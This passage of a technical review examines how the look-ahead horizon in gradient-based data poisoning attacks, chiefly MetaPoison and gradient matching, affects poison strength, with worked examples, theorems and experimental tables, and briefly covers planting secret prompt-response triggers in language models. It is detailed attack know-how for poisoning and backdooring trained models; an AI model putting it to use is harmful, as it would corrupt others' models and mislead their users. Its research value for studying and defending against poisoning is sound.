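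Finally, a short horizon can get the sign of a poison's effect wrong. For example, suppose a poison shifts the minimum by $+1$ in the fast direction and $-3$ in the slow one. After two steps its gain is $0.19-3\times0.002\approx+0.18$, so it looks helpful to the attacker. After full training the gain is $1-3=-2$, so the attacker would have been better off leaving the data alone.

A moderately longer horizon doesn't fix the sign error. The gain from this poison rises until step 34, where it reaches 0.87, and becomes negative only at step 406. An attacker who went from 2 steps to 34 would therefore become more confident in a poison whose gain eventually turns negative. Even 400 steps would give the wrong sign. In this example, finding no improvement at a few slightly longer horizons wouldn't show that the horizon was long enough.

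### Pixel limits and many slow directions

MetaPoison limits the edit to each color value separately, rather than limiting the sum of the squared edits. If one pixel affected only the fast weight and another only the slow weight, the attacker would change both pixels as much as allowed, and the direction error wouldn't matter as long as the two-step hypergradient got the signs right.

But a pixel typically affects many weights at once. We can extend the example to many pixels, whose effects on the fast and slow weights are independent random numbers of the same typical size. The two-step hypergradient then depends almost entirely on the fast effect. Under the per-pixel limit, its direction error becomes a sign error on about a quarter of the pixels, those whose slow effect opposes the fast effect and is between 1 and 95 times as large. On average, the resulting poison achieves about 71% of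 the best possible gain, the same fraction as under the budget of squares.

The loss also grows with the number of slow directions. With one fast direction, 99 slow ones and the sum-of-squares budget, the best possible gain is 10, but the two-step choice achieves only about 2. The 29% loss in the two-weight example is modest partly because there are only two weights. But if the attacker's goal depended mainly on the fast direction, the two-step choice would be nearly perfect.

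The example uses the same learning rate as MetaPoison's first 100 epochs, so the formula can serve as a rough illustration for that attack. Its result depends roughly on the curvature times the sum of the learning rates. That sum is 0.2 over MetaPoison's two steps and about 4,220 over the victim's whole run, including the later reductions in learning rate. A direction with curvature 0.001 would complete about 98% of its shift during full training but 0.02% in two steps. This shows how much slow movement a two-step look-ahead could miss, but it doesn't estimate the actual error, which depends on where in weight space the poisons take effect.

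### How far the example reaches

The attacker's objective in the example is linear, so every bit of gain counts equally. A targeted attack, however, succeeds only if the gain is large enough to get the parrot labeled a dog. If a gain of 0.8 is enough, the two-step poison, with a gain of 1.01, succeeds just as well as the best poison, with 1.41. If the target needs 1.2, only the best poison succeeds. A short horizon could therefore make no difference on easy targets but cause the attack to fail on hard ones, so a high success rate on easy targets wouldn't rule out the problem.

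The example also has fixed curvature and no noise, but in real training the two interact. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (ICML 2026) argues that noise from small batches reduces the curvature of the sharpest directions during training. A direction's speed can therefore change during a run, so no single factor like 95 describes the whole run.

Much of what a network learns seems to come from movement in the slow, flatter directions, which a short horizon discounts. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) found that although the gradient points mostly along a few sharp directions, removing that part of each update works as well as the normal update. The sharp directions aren't useless, though, because in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training only in the flat directions sped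 up progress at first but later became unstable. These results are all about the training loss, and an attack on a single photograph might still work mainly through sharp directions, in which case truncation would do it little harm.

There is a poisoning attack that contains the example's formula almost exactly. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, wanted to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. They used a theory of infinitely wide networks in which the predictions after $t$ steps have a closed formula, so the attacker can choose any horizon without unrolling. The formula contains the factor

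$$1-e^{-\eta\lambda t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of a matrix of similarities between training images. This is the continuous-time version of $1-(1-0.1h)^n$, with $\lambda$ in the place of the curvature.

Largely as expected from that formula, short horizons produced simple, low-frequency patterns, and an infinite horizon produced fine, high-frequency ones. When Yuan and Wu simulated training on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with the infinite-width model, the infinite-horizon poisons did the most damage in the long run, after about a million steps. This result doesn't cover victims that stop early. It is better evidence than the two-weight example, because it involves real images and thousands of directions, and the poisons differ only in the horizon. It is still a favorable case for the theory, since the same formula describes both the attacker's surrogate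 and the simulated victim, and the attacker poisons the whole training set. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports that several newer attacks outperform this one, but that doesn't affect the comparison between horizons.

Both the two-weight example and the infinite-width theory leave out feature learning. Real networks change how they represent images during training, and this can reverse the effect of a training example even without the curvature effects calculated above. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to learn the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds. Having a dog in the training data helped the network learn about sparrows during the first stage,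 since both are animals, but made it worse on sparrows during the second.

Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining the network without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training. This is close to a direct test of the sign error because it measures how one change to the training data affects the loss at different times. They also found sign flips in the Pythia language models, where opening and closing brackets and similar symbols helped the model learn about each other very early in training but hindered it soon afterwards. These are estimates of influence within ordinary data that nobody had optimized to do harm, and the main experiment used a simple linear network.

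With stages like these, the result of an attack like MetaPoison would depend on the choice of checkpoints. In look-aheads from the first stage, adding dogs would appear to help with sparrows, while in those from the second it would appear to hurt. The average could come out either way regardless of the dogs' effect on the finished network, because it would depend on how many checkpoints fell in each stage.

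## Do the proofs that a few steps suffice cover poisoning?

Huang and colleagues give four reasons for differentiating through only two training steps:

- Truncation error shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. Shaban and colleagues proved this under conditions that Huang and colleagues call mild.
- Numerical error grows with every unrolled step, so later steps may distort the hypergradient. The source for this is the work of Maclaurin and colleagues.
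- The exact hypergradient of a single training run overfits to that run, while a small $K$ acts as a regularizer. The evidence is an experiment by Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*.
- Two steps are cheap, whereas unrolling all of training is intractable.

The point about cost is hard to dispute, but it only explains why an attacker would want a small $K$, not why a small $K$ should work. The other three reasons rest on results from hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, which may or may not carry over to poisoning. (Huang and colleagues also compared several horizons directly, and the next section covers that experiment.)

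### How fast the truncation error shrinks

The theorem is about backward truncation, which keeps only the last $K$ terms of the full hypergradient. Shaban and colleagues assume that the training loss is twice differentiable, and that its curvature lies between a minimum $\mu>0$ and a maximum $\beta$ in every direction. A loss with such a minimum is strongly convex: it is shaped like a bowl, with no flat directions. They also assume plain gradient descent with a learning rate $\alpha$ of at most $1/\beta$. The error in the truncated hypergradient is then at most

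$$\frac{(1-\alpha\mu)^K}{\alpha\mu}\;\|g_T\|\;\max_t\|B_t\|,$$

where the maximum runs over the steps that the attacker drops.

The proof is short. In a direction with curvature $h$, the matrix $A_t$ multiplies a change in the weights by $1-\alpha h$, which is at most $1-\alpha\mu$. Every dropped term is multiplied by at least $K$ of these matrices, which together scale it by at most $(1-\alpha\mu)^K$. Summing the dropped terms gives the $\alpha\mu$ in the denominator.

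This bound falls exponentially with $K$, at a rate that depends only on $\alpha\mu$. Reducing it tenfold takes about 22 steps if $\alpha\mu=0.1$, but about 2,300 steps if $\alpha\mu=0.001$. These are the values for the fast and slow directions in the two-weight example, and the slow one determines the bound because $\mu$ is the smallest curvature. With $K=2$, the bound in that example is only 0.2% lower than with $K=0$, when the attacker has no hypergradient.

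For a deep network, $\mu$ may well be zero, which would make the bound infinite. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, note that the usual approximations to a neural network's curvature matrix are singular, meaning that some directions have no curvature. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would add a little curvature in every direction, but Huang and colleagues leave it off by default. Even if a typical weight decay of 0.0005 guaranteed that much curvature everywhere, a tenfold reduction would take about 46,000 steps at their initial learning rate, which is more than half of the victim's training.

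Shaban and colleagues also give a version of the bound that requires strong convexity only around the last $K$ steps. It replaces the $1/(\alpha\mu)$ with $2^{T-K+1}$, because in the worst case each earlier step doubles a change in the weights. For 80,000 training steps and $K=2$, that factor has about 24,000 digits. The real error is surely far smaller, but the theorem doesn't give a useful limit on it.

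Their experiments suggest that the convexity assumption also matters in practice. They trained a small convolutional network to classify handwritten characters and compared truncated hypergradients with exact ones. The error fell exponentially with $K$ only when the training loss included a regularization term.

However, truncation can work much better than the bound guarantees. In another experiment, Shaban and colleagues gave a linear digit classifier 5,000 training examples, half of them mislabeled, and used hypergradients to choose how much weight each example should get. Training took 100 steps. Differentiating through only the last 5 gave a test accuracy of 88.05%, compared with 88.33% for all 100. The regularization in that experiment ensures an $\alpha\mu$ of only 0.002, so the bound for $K=5$ is just 1% lower than for $K=0$. The task is fairly close to poisoning, since it also optimizes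 training data, but the full run was 800 times shorter than MetaPoison's.

### The theorem is about a different kind of truncation

MetaPoison uses look-ahead truncation instead. It differentiates through every step it simulates, so its error under the theorem would be zero. The theorem has no term for the error from scoring the attack too early.

Backward truncation with $K=2$ would be accurate only if the terms from all earlier steps were negligible, meaning that two steps of training erased nearly all of a poison's effect on the adversarial loss. If that were true, only the last few batches would matter to the finished network, and the early exposures that MetaPoison simulates would be irrelevant.

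Huang and colleagues instead attribute their attack's success to small shifts that add up over training. This requires part of each shift to remain until the network next trains on the same picture, about 400 steps later. If they are right, the attack works because the effects of poisons last, but the theorem would justify $K=2$ only if those effects faded almost immediately.

Shaban and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to comparing the two kinds of truncation directly. In the handwritten-character task, the network learns a new set of characters from one example of each. When they optimized the settings of this procedure using 50 training steps and differentiated through only the last one, accuracy was 97.7%. When they shortened training itself to one step and differentiated through that, accuracy was 96.6% after the same number of updates. The difference is small, but it means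 about 50% more errors, even though both methods differentiate through a single step. Each update was four times faster with the shorter version, however, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computing time might still prefer it.

### Does a short hypergradient at least point the right way?

A badly scaled hypergradient is still useful to an attacker if following it improves the poisons. In a stronger result than the error bound, Shaban and colleagues prove that under certain conditions even the last step alone gives a descent direction, so a small enough move along it lowers the true objective. Repeating such moves eventually leads to a point where the exact hypergradient is zero, so the bias doesn't affect where the optimization can stop.

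This is consistent with the two-weight example, in which the short horizon got the sign of a poison's effect wrong, because that example doesn't meet the condition that the optimized settings can push the weights in every direction. If the attacker can shift the minimum separately in the fast and slow directions, the two-step hypergradient of the gain is $(0.19,\,0.002)$ and the full one is $(1,\,1)$. The signs agree, so the short hypergradient is useful. But if the attacker can only choose how strongly to apply the poison that shifts the minimum by $+1$ and $-3$, the two-step derivative is $+0.18$ and the full one is $-2$, so the attacker changes the strength in the wrong direction.

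Poisoning is closer to the second case. The condition requires at least as many adjustable values as the network has weights, and it has to hold at individual training steps. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 color values, and many of MetaPoison's batches contain no poison. Shaban and colleagues conjecture that the condition can be relaxed for $K>1$, but the example above has $K=2$, so it can't be dropped entirely.

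In their experiments, optimization with a truncated hypergradient stalled on the mislabeled-digits task at points where the exact hypergradient wasn't zero, even though the task met almost all of the theorem's conditions apart from this one. In a task that combined several linear image classifiers, the one-step hypergradient sometimes pointed more than 90 degrees away from the exact one. Truncation barely reduced test accuracy in either case.

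MetaPoison also uses the Adam optimizer, whose first updates move every color value by about the same amount. Suppose that, for two color values, the short hypergradient is $(1,\,0.1)$ and the full one is $(1,\,-3)$. Their dot product is positive ($0.7$), so a small step against the short hypergradient lowers the adversarial loss. But if the optimizer moves both values equally far, the loss changes in proportion to $-(1-3)=+2$ and the attack gets worse. The proof covers plain gradient descent, which would move the second value only a tenth as far as the first.

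The pixel limits also weaken the guarantee about where optimization stops. The best poisons are usually at the limits, where the exact hypergradient isn't zero and its direction determines which poisons are best. This is how the two-step attacker in the earlier example gained only 1.01 when 1.41 was possible.

Shaban and colleagues also give a counterexample, in which truncation leads to the wrong answer however long the optimization runs. It requires an objective that depends on the optimized settings directly, as well as through training. A simple version has one weight $w$ and one setting $p$. Training pulls $w$ toward $p$, and the objective is

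$$\tfrac12 w^2+\tfrac12(p-1)^2.$$

After full training, $w=p$, so the best choice is $p=0.5$. With a learning rate of 0.1, differentiating through two steps captures only 19% of the first term's gradient but all of the second's. The optimizer therefore settles where $0.19p+(p-1)=0$, at $p\approx0.84$.

MetaPoison avoids this because its adversarial loss depends on the poisons only through the weights. But some attackers might use a penalty for visible edits, or for edits a filter could flag, instead of a hard limit. Truncation would then shrink the attack's part of the hypergradient but not the penalty's, so the optimization would weight stealth too heavily and produce weaker poisons.

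### Short series for the inverse curvature

Another way to see what truncation loses is to compare it with implicit differentiation, the method that early poisoning attacks used on simple models. If training has reached an exact minimum, the hypergradient is

$$-\,g\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_p\nabla_wL_{\text{train}},$$

where $H$ is the curvature matrix at that minimum. Shaban and colleagues show that $K$ steps of backward truncation amount to replacing $H^{-1}$ with the first $K$ terms of an infinite series, the same sum that appeared in the discussion of slow directions.

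The series converges slowly if the problem is poorly conditioned, meaning the largest curvature is many times the smallest. With a ratio of 100 and the best learning rate the theorem allows, a tenfold reduction in error takes about 230 terms. Conjugate gradient, another method for solving the same linear system, takes about 22 steps. But implicit differentiation, unlike truncated unrolling, requires training to have converged.

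Liao and colleagues measured how accurate such approximations are on a linear regression problem with 100 data points, where they could compute the exact inverse. Adding weights worsens the conditioning, and with 500 weights the model has more weights than data points, as most deep networks do. The table gives the relative error of each approximate inverse after rescaling it to fit the exact one as well as possible.

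| Approximation to the inverse | 10 weights | 100 weights | 500 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix (one-step unrolling) | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Series, 3 terms | 11% | 25% | 80% |
| Series, 20 terms | 2.2% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Series, 50 terms | 0.01% | 0.56% | 14% |
| Conjugate gradient, 10 steps | 0.06% | 0.09% | 7.8% |

Fifty terms are nearly exact for 10 weights but leave a 14% error for 500. With 500 weights, three terms also do worse than the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, so adding a few terms doesn't always help. This error measure depends most on the flattest directions, so it would overstate the problem for a poison that works mainly through sharp ones. Liao and colleagues instead propose a structured approximation to the curvature matrix that needs little compute, and they also test it on poisoning.

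Even full unrolling can misestimate how the exact minimum responds. In *The Curse of Unrolling*, Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) found that for quadratic losses, the error in the unrolled derivative can grow before it shrinks. With a large learning rate, this initial phase lasts for a number of steps proportional to the condition number, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature. A smaller learning rate avoids it but slows convergence. The effect arises when the optimized settings change the curvature, as editing a training image generally does. The two-weight example kept the curvature fixed, so it omits this source of error.

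*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) shows that leaving the early steps out of the differentiation reduces the error and saves memory. This is a good argument for backward truncation, at least under the paper's main assumption that every training step brings any two sets of weights closer together. But it doesn't support a short look-ahead, which leaves out the late steps. If the attacker wants to know how a victim's weights respond after exactly $T$ steps, the full sum is correct by definition.

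### Do long unrolls break down numerically?

The numerical error that Maclaurin and colleagues describe comes mainly from how they save memory. They run training backwards from the final weights to recompute the earlier ones, instead of storing the weights after every step. Training with momentum repeatedly multiplies a velocity by a number such as 0.9, and each multiplication loses a little precision. Running backwards divides by 0.9 at each step, which magnifies a rounding error about 38,000-fold over 100 steps.

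They also solved this problem in the same paper by storing the lost bits, which makes the reversal exact. With a momentum of 0.9, this still needs 200 times less memory than storing everything. An attacker who uses checkpointing never runs training backwards, so this error doesn't arise.

Maclaurin and colleagues do report a more serious difficulty. At high learning rates, training can become chaotic, so that a tiny change in a setting leads to a very different result. When they trained a network with two hidden layers for just 50 steps, the gradient with respect to the learning rate became useless once that rate was high. It was still the correct derivative at that point, but it could not be used to predict how the loss would change over any useful distance. They partly avoided this by starting with small learning rates and stopping when the hypergradient began to grow.

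The cause is again the product of $A$ matrices. If the loss curves downward in some direction, $1-\alpha h$ is greater than 1 and a change in the weights along that direction grows at every step. Growth by a factor of 1.001 per step compounds to about $5\times10^{34}$ over 80,000 steps. Curvature above $2/\alpha$ also makes changes grow, and flips their sign at each step.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) looked for this behavior in several systems, including a small digit-recognition network trained by a learned optimizer. They differentiated the loss with respect to the optimizer's settings. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the length of the unroll for some settings, but only modestly for others. They had picked the starting point and direction from ten candidates to highlight the instability. Long unrolls can therefore make gradients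 explode, but whether they do depends on the training run.

They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, called Ant, to walk. Differentiating through all 400 steps of the simulation never produced a useful way of moving, despite an extensive search over settings. Truncation worked, but only within a narrow band of lengths. When the truncation was too short, the robot usually learned to lunge a small distance and stay on its feet. So an exact gradient can be worse than a truncated one, but a very short truncation can also produce behavior that pays off only in the short run. (A robot's contacts with the ground make its simulation unusually chaotic, so the useful lengths don't carry over to poisoning.)

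Two of Huang and colleagues' arguments for $K=2$, that truncation is accurate and that long unrolls are unstable, can't both hold along the same directions. If the $A$ matrices shrink changes in the weights, they also shrink rounding errors, so a long unroll is stable. If they magnify changes, a long unroll may explode, but the terms that truncation drops are large.

Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, measured both situations in language models that run the same block of layers several times. In Parcae-140m, the backward signal shrinks to about 0.8 times its size with each loop. Backpropagating through only the last of 16 loops lost 81% of the gradient, and going through the last 8 lost 18%. In Ouro, the signal grows, and backpropagating through two of the four loops lost 81%.

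However, losing most of the gradient didn't necessarily make training much worse. When Merin fine-tuned Parcae with only one of 32 loops in the backward pass, the loss was about 0.04 higher than with all 32, compared with a benefit of 0.18 from training the loop at all. These models were already trained, though, and the runs were short.

### Overfitting to one training run

The overfitting experiment that Huang and colleagues cite is not about the randomness of training. Franceschi and colleagues used a linear model to classify characters from 100 classes, and tuned a matrix that transforms the images' features. They had three training and three validation examples per class. More inner training steps brought their solution closer to the exact bilevel one but made it less accurate on new examples. Four steps were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the validation set.

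The matrix had overfitted to 300 validation examples. In a targeted poisoning attack, the picture of the parrot takes the place of the validation set, and the attacker's goal is to fit that one picture. The attacker must instead avoid overfitting to one set of starting weights and one batch order. The inner problem in this experiment has a single solution that doesn't depend on either, so we can't learn about that kind of overfitting from it.

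The experiment also shortened training itself and differentiated through all of it, so in that respect it resembles a look-ahead more than backward truncation. In a later experiment on learning from one image per class, Franceschi and colleagues ignored how the inner training responds to the settings, and accuracy fell from 47.5% to 41.1%. A less accurate hypergradient therefore isn't always a helpful regularizer.

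Huang and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence. Poisons they crafted on a single surrogate failed on newly initialized networks. They also reran the attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues, which unrolls all of training. It worked against a victim with the same starting weights as the surrogate but had no effect on victims with different ones.

However, that attack used one fixed starting point, without restarts or multiple surrogates. Its failure supports averaging over many training runs. Maclaurin and colleagues, for example, unrolled 100 steps to tune learning rates and used new random starting weights for every hypergradient to avoid overfitting to one initialization. An attacker with enough compute can address the overfitting by averaging full hypergradients over several runs, without shortening the horizon.

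### When a biased hypergradient is better

The main reason to accept a short horizon is that averaging exact hypergradients may take too many runs. If the attacker averages over $n$ independent runs, the expected squared error of the result is

$$\|\text{bias}\|^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{n}.$$

The exact hypergradient has no bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of training. A two-step hypergradient probably has a much smaller variance, but it has a bias that using more surrogates does not remove. With 24 runs of each, the exact version is sure to be more accurate if its variance is less than 24 times the square of the two-step bias. If training is chaotic, the variance could exceed that threshold by many orders of magnitude, and the two-step version is then clearly better. A fixed compute budget also favors short horizons, because one full run takes as much compute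 as thousands of look-aheads.

The bias does the most harm when later training erases or reverses the effects of the first two steps. An attacker could then try an intermediate horizon, long enough to include more of the slow effects but short enough to keep the variance manageable. In the robot experiment, only an intermediate horizon worked, and none of the theory here shows that $K=2$ is the right horizon for poisoning.

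## Do longer horizons produce stronger poisons in experiments?

The most direct test is a short experiment in the appendix of the MetaPoison paper. Huang and colleagues crafted poisons with horizons from $K=1$ to $K=12$ steps and compared how often the attack succeeded on victims trained from scratch. Poisons crafted with $K=1$ were clearly weaker. The success rate was about the same from 2 to 9 steps and slightly higher at 12. They recommend $K=2$ because it works nearly as well as longer horizons and takes less compute.

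That choice is sensible within the range they tested, but the range is very narrow. The longest look-ahead, twelve steps, is 0.015% of the victim's 80,000 training steps and 3% of one epoch. A network trains on each poison about once every 400 steps, so a twelve-step look-ahead rarely includes a second exposure to the same poison. The experiment therefore hardly tests whether it would help to simulate how small shifts add up over many exposures.

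A flat success rate from 2 to 12 steps is weak evidence that short-horizon bias is negligible, because we would expect the same result if the bias were large. In the two-weight example from earlier, an attacker who optimizes the two-step gain ends up with a gain of 1.010 after full training. Optimizing the 12-step gain raises this only to 1.016, although 1.41 is possible. The attacker would need a horizon of about 400 steps to reach 1.26.

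The example doesn't explain why $K=1$ did worse, since a one-step attacker would also gain 1.010, and Huang and colleagues don't explain it either. One difference is that $K=2$ is the shortest horizon at which the hypergradient includes any effect of later training on an earlier exposure (the term with $A_2$). If that is the reason, it hints that later training matters, but we can't infer much from it about how many later steps are worth simulating.

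Within this range, the choice of surrogates seems to have mattered more than the horizon. Success rose with the number of surrogates until it leveled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights raised average success from 51% to 60% over 100 victims. The 9-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points if the victims are independent, so an experiment of similar size could easily miss a real gain of several points from a longer horizon.

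### The two-step loss is a poor guide to the trained victim

In the earlier frog experiment, the two-step loss leveled off near update 25, but fully trained victims kept getting easier to fool up to update 200. The two-step hypergradient can't have pointed mostly in the wrong direction, because following it kept improving the poisons long after the two-step loss had leveled off.

Running more updates at the same horizon is therefore a tested way for an attacker to use spare computing time. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer horizon would have reached the same result sooner or produced a better one.

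Comparing horizons requires training victims to completion, because crafting losses at different horizons aren't comparable. A 12-step loss could be lower than a two-step loss just because the poisons have had more steps to act.

Independent work offers some support for the idea that exposures need to accumulate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depended on how many poisoned examples a language model had trained on, rather than on their share of the data. It hypothesizes that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned examples to learn the behavior. If the same is true of image classifiers, a look-ahead containing only one exposure could never reach a successful attack, however good the poisons were.

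MetaPoison's results can also be improved without changing the horizon. Huang and colleagues crafted 500 poison dogs directly and compared them with 500 taken from a larger set of 5,000 that they had crafted together. They did this six times for each method and trained 300 victims on every set. The 500 from the larger set worked better, although they were edits of the same 500 pictures, under the same limits and with the same horizon. So crafting 500 poisons directly with $K=2$ doesn't find even the best 500 that MetaPoison can produce. Huang and colleagues suggest that more adjustable pixels make the optimization easier.

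One attack may beat another because it was optimized over a longer horizon or because its optimizer worked better, which complicates every comparison between attacks.

### Gradient matching: a strong attack with no unrolling

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) dropped unrolling altogether. If an attacker could add the parrot to the training set with the label "dog", ordinary training would teach the network the mistake. A clean-label attacker can't do that, so the attack edits pictures of dogs so that training on them pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabeled parrot would.

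To do this, the attacker takes one network already trained on clean data and keeps its weights $w$ fixed. Let $\ell_i(w,p)$ be the training loss on poison $i$. The attacker then minimizes

$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_w L_{\text{adv}}(w),\;\sum_i\nabla_w \ell_i(w,p)\Big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. The attacker runs 250 updates from each of eight random starting points and keeps the poisons with the best match.

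This is closely related to a look-ahead with $K=1$. After one training step, the adversarial loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{adv}}(w)-\alpha\,\nabla_w L_{\text{adv}}(w)\cdot\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,p).$$

To first order, minimizing the attacker's loss after one training step means making the dot product of the attacker's gradient and the poisoned training gradient large. Gradient matching instead maximizes the cosine between them, which ignores their sizes. It uses no information about later training steps.

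In experiments on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and trained eight new victim models for each of ten targets. Gradient matching, which has a shorter horizon than MetaPoison, succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, while MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time. Against a smaller convolutional network, the rates were 86% and 35%. These results appear to favor the shorter horizon.

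But the comparison wasn't on equal terms, because they ran MetaPoison without its color shift and with larger pixel edits than its settings had been tuned for. On the smaller network, gradient matching could change each color value by up to 32. MetaPoison did worse with that limit than with a limit of 16, so they report its result at 16. They acknowledge that better settings might have helped MetaPoison.

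Data augmentation may matter even more. The victims trained on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each picture, and gradient matching simulated these changes while crafting the poisons. When Geiping and colleagues turned the simulation off, gradient matching's success rate on ResNet-18 fell to 32.5%, with a standard error of 12 points. MetaPoison reached 42.5% against the same kind of victim, with the same share of poisons and the same edit limit. Its default settings leave augmentation out of crafting, and Geiping and colleagues don't mention adding it. Much of the difference between the two methods could therefore come from preparing for augmentation rather than from the choice between one step and two.

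The experiments do establish that an attacker can succeed without simulating any training. Skipping the simulation made it possible to attack ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and edits of at most 8, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's label in eight of ten cases. Crafting the poisons took less than four GPU-hours, while Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 GPU-days.

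The approach also works on language models. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to write texts that teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appears in the training data. They wanted to help a dataset's owner detect whether someone had trained on it. They crafted the texts on one model, then trained another from a different random start on billions of tokens (word fragments). When that model had 360 million parameters and the poisoned texts made up 0.003% of the tokens, the secret response appeared among its top guesses so often that the odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in $10^{14}$. Inserting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data worked even better.

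### Why matching can work over a long run

Geiping and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. If the training gradient stays aligned with the adversarial gradient and the learning rate is small enough, every training step lowers the adversarial loss. Under these conditions, optimizing a greedy attack for the short run doesn't conflict with its long-run goal.

The attack depends on the alignment lasting, because the attacker optimizes it at only one set of weights and the victim passes through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment while training a poisoned ResNet-18 and found that its average was positive in every epoch. In a clean network, it turned negative after the first phase of training. This result supports the short-horizon attack because it covers the victim's whole run, but it doesn't show that the poisons are the best available. The adversarial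 loss could fall at every step and still fall much more slowly than it would with other poisons.

Gradient matching doesn't necessarily have the same bias as a two-step look-ahead, either. In the two-weight example, the two-step attacker uses almost the whole budget on the fast direction, because a shift there produces a large push immediately. An attacker who maximizes the cosine aims for equal pushes in both directions. A shift in the slow direction produces only a hundredth of the push that the same shift produces in the fast one, so this attacker puts almost the whole budget into the slow direction. The final gain is again about 1.01 out of a possible 1.41, but for the opposite reason. An attack that ignores all later training can thus favor slow directions too much, so a shorter horizon doesn't always mean more bias toward fast ones.

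### Full unrolling has failed and succeeded

The early evidence for long horizons was discouraging. MetaPoison reran the attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues with 5% of the data poisoned. The attack raised error by 6 percentage points more than flipping labels did, but this advantage disappeared when the victim had new starting weights. However, the attack never varied the surrogate's starting weights, and a two-step attack that also kept them fixed might not have transferred either.

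Engstrom and colleagues tested the missing combination, a full unroll with new starting weights. For each update to the poisons, they trained a network from new random weights on reshuffled data and differentiated through the entire run. This attack, described earlier, cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 78%. For comparison, they note that a single-layer network reaches 83% on clean data.

The attack that used a full hypergradient relied on only one training run per update, whereas MetaPoison averages over 24 surrogates. Its poisons still worked on new networks, despite the randomness of individual runs. This is the best evidence against the view that exact hypergradients are bound to overfit.

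But the result depended on changing the surrogate. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through a standard training procedure, the hypergradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimization. They first had to make training smoother, so that a small change in the data would affect the final weights more predictably. Among other changes, they moved some layers, replaced one type of pooling with another and scaled down the network's output. Following the hypergradient also raised the validation loss further when training was smoother.

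If someone extended MetaPoison's experiment to thousands of steps on an ordinary network and the attack got worse, unusable gradients might be the cause rather than the longer horizon itself. The poisons themselves don't need a smooth victim network, since they kept about 70% of their effect on a standard one.

"Full training" was also fairly short in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment. The main text describes a run of 12 epochs, while the appendix lists 18, which at their batch size is about 1,900 or 2,900 steps respectively. MetaPoison's victims train for 80,000 steps. Engstrom and colleagues matched the horizon to the length of the victim's training, but they didn't show that differentiating through a run 30 or 40 times longer would work, or that their poisons would be as harmful to a network trained for that long.

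The earlier attack that Engstrom and colleagues used as a baseline doesn't simulate training, so it has no horizon in the usual sense. MetaPoison's own attempt at the same goal is a more relevant comparison. Huang and colleagues changed their adversarial loss to the average over a random batch of held-out images, and their poisons raised CIFAR-10 error by a few percentage points. They suggest that the attack is harder because so many images constrain the poisons at once. Engstrom and colleagues did much more damage with the full hypergradient, which fits the idea that MetaPoison's two steps are too few for this goal. But the gap might be due entirely to the freedom they gave their attacker, who could replace an image with any other valid image and choose its label too, whereas MetaPoison kept the labels and made edits that are hard to see.

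Engstrom and colleagues also used a shorter horizon in a separate task, selecting training data for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The model trained for 3,125 steps. They estimated each example's value by giving it extra weight only at step 2,800 and measuring the effect on the final model 325 steps later. They used the result to estimate the effect of adding the example throughout training. The selected data beat the previous best method by about as much as that method had beaten no selection. They chose the step partly to keep the hypergradient smooth, and they don't report how the result changes with the horizon. Still, a horizon of about a tenth of the run was enough for a large improvement in a task that, like poisoning, aims to find training data with a particular effect.

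### Better curvature helps, but simple methods can still win

Estimating the inverse curvature directly is another way to include long-run effects, since truncation approximates it with a few terms of a series. Liao and colleagues took an existing attack that aims to lower overall accuracy and replaced its inverse-curvature calculation with their structured approximation. They then trained new classifiers on data with 3% poison. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

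| Victim | Original attack | With the new approximation | Flipping labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2.78 | 5.40 | 1.52 |
| Small fully connected network, digits | 1.48 | 3.99 | 0.05 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 0.17 |

Crafting time for the convolutional network also fell from 21.5 hours to 6.2. The goal, the data and the victims stayed the same, so this comparison is much cleaner than those between different attacks. It suggests a more useful hypergradient can make poisons considerably stronger, even if the attacker changes nothing else.

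This experiment doesn't compare horizons, though. The original attack also used curvature, and the new version may have done better because its calculation was more stable rather than because it captured more of the slow directions. The convolutional network reached only 64% accuracy on clean data, and even the stronger attack did modest damage.

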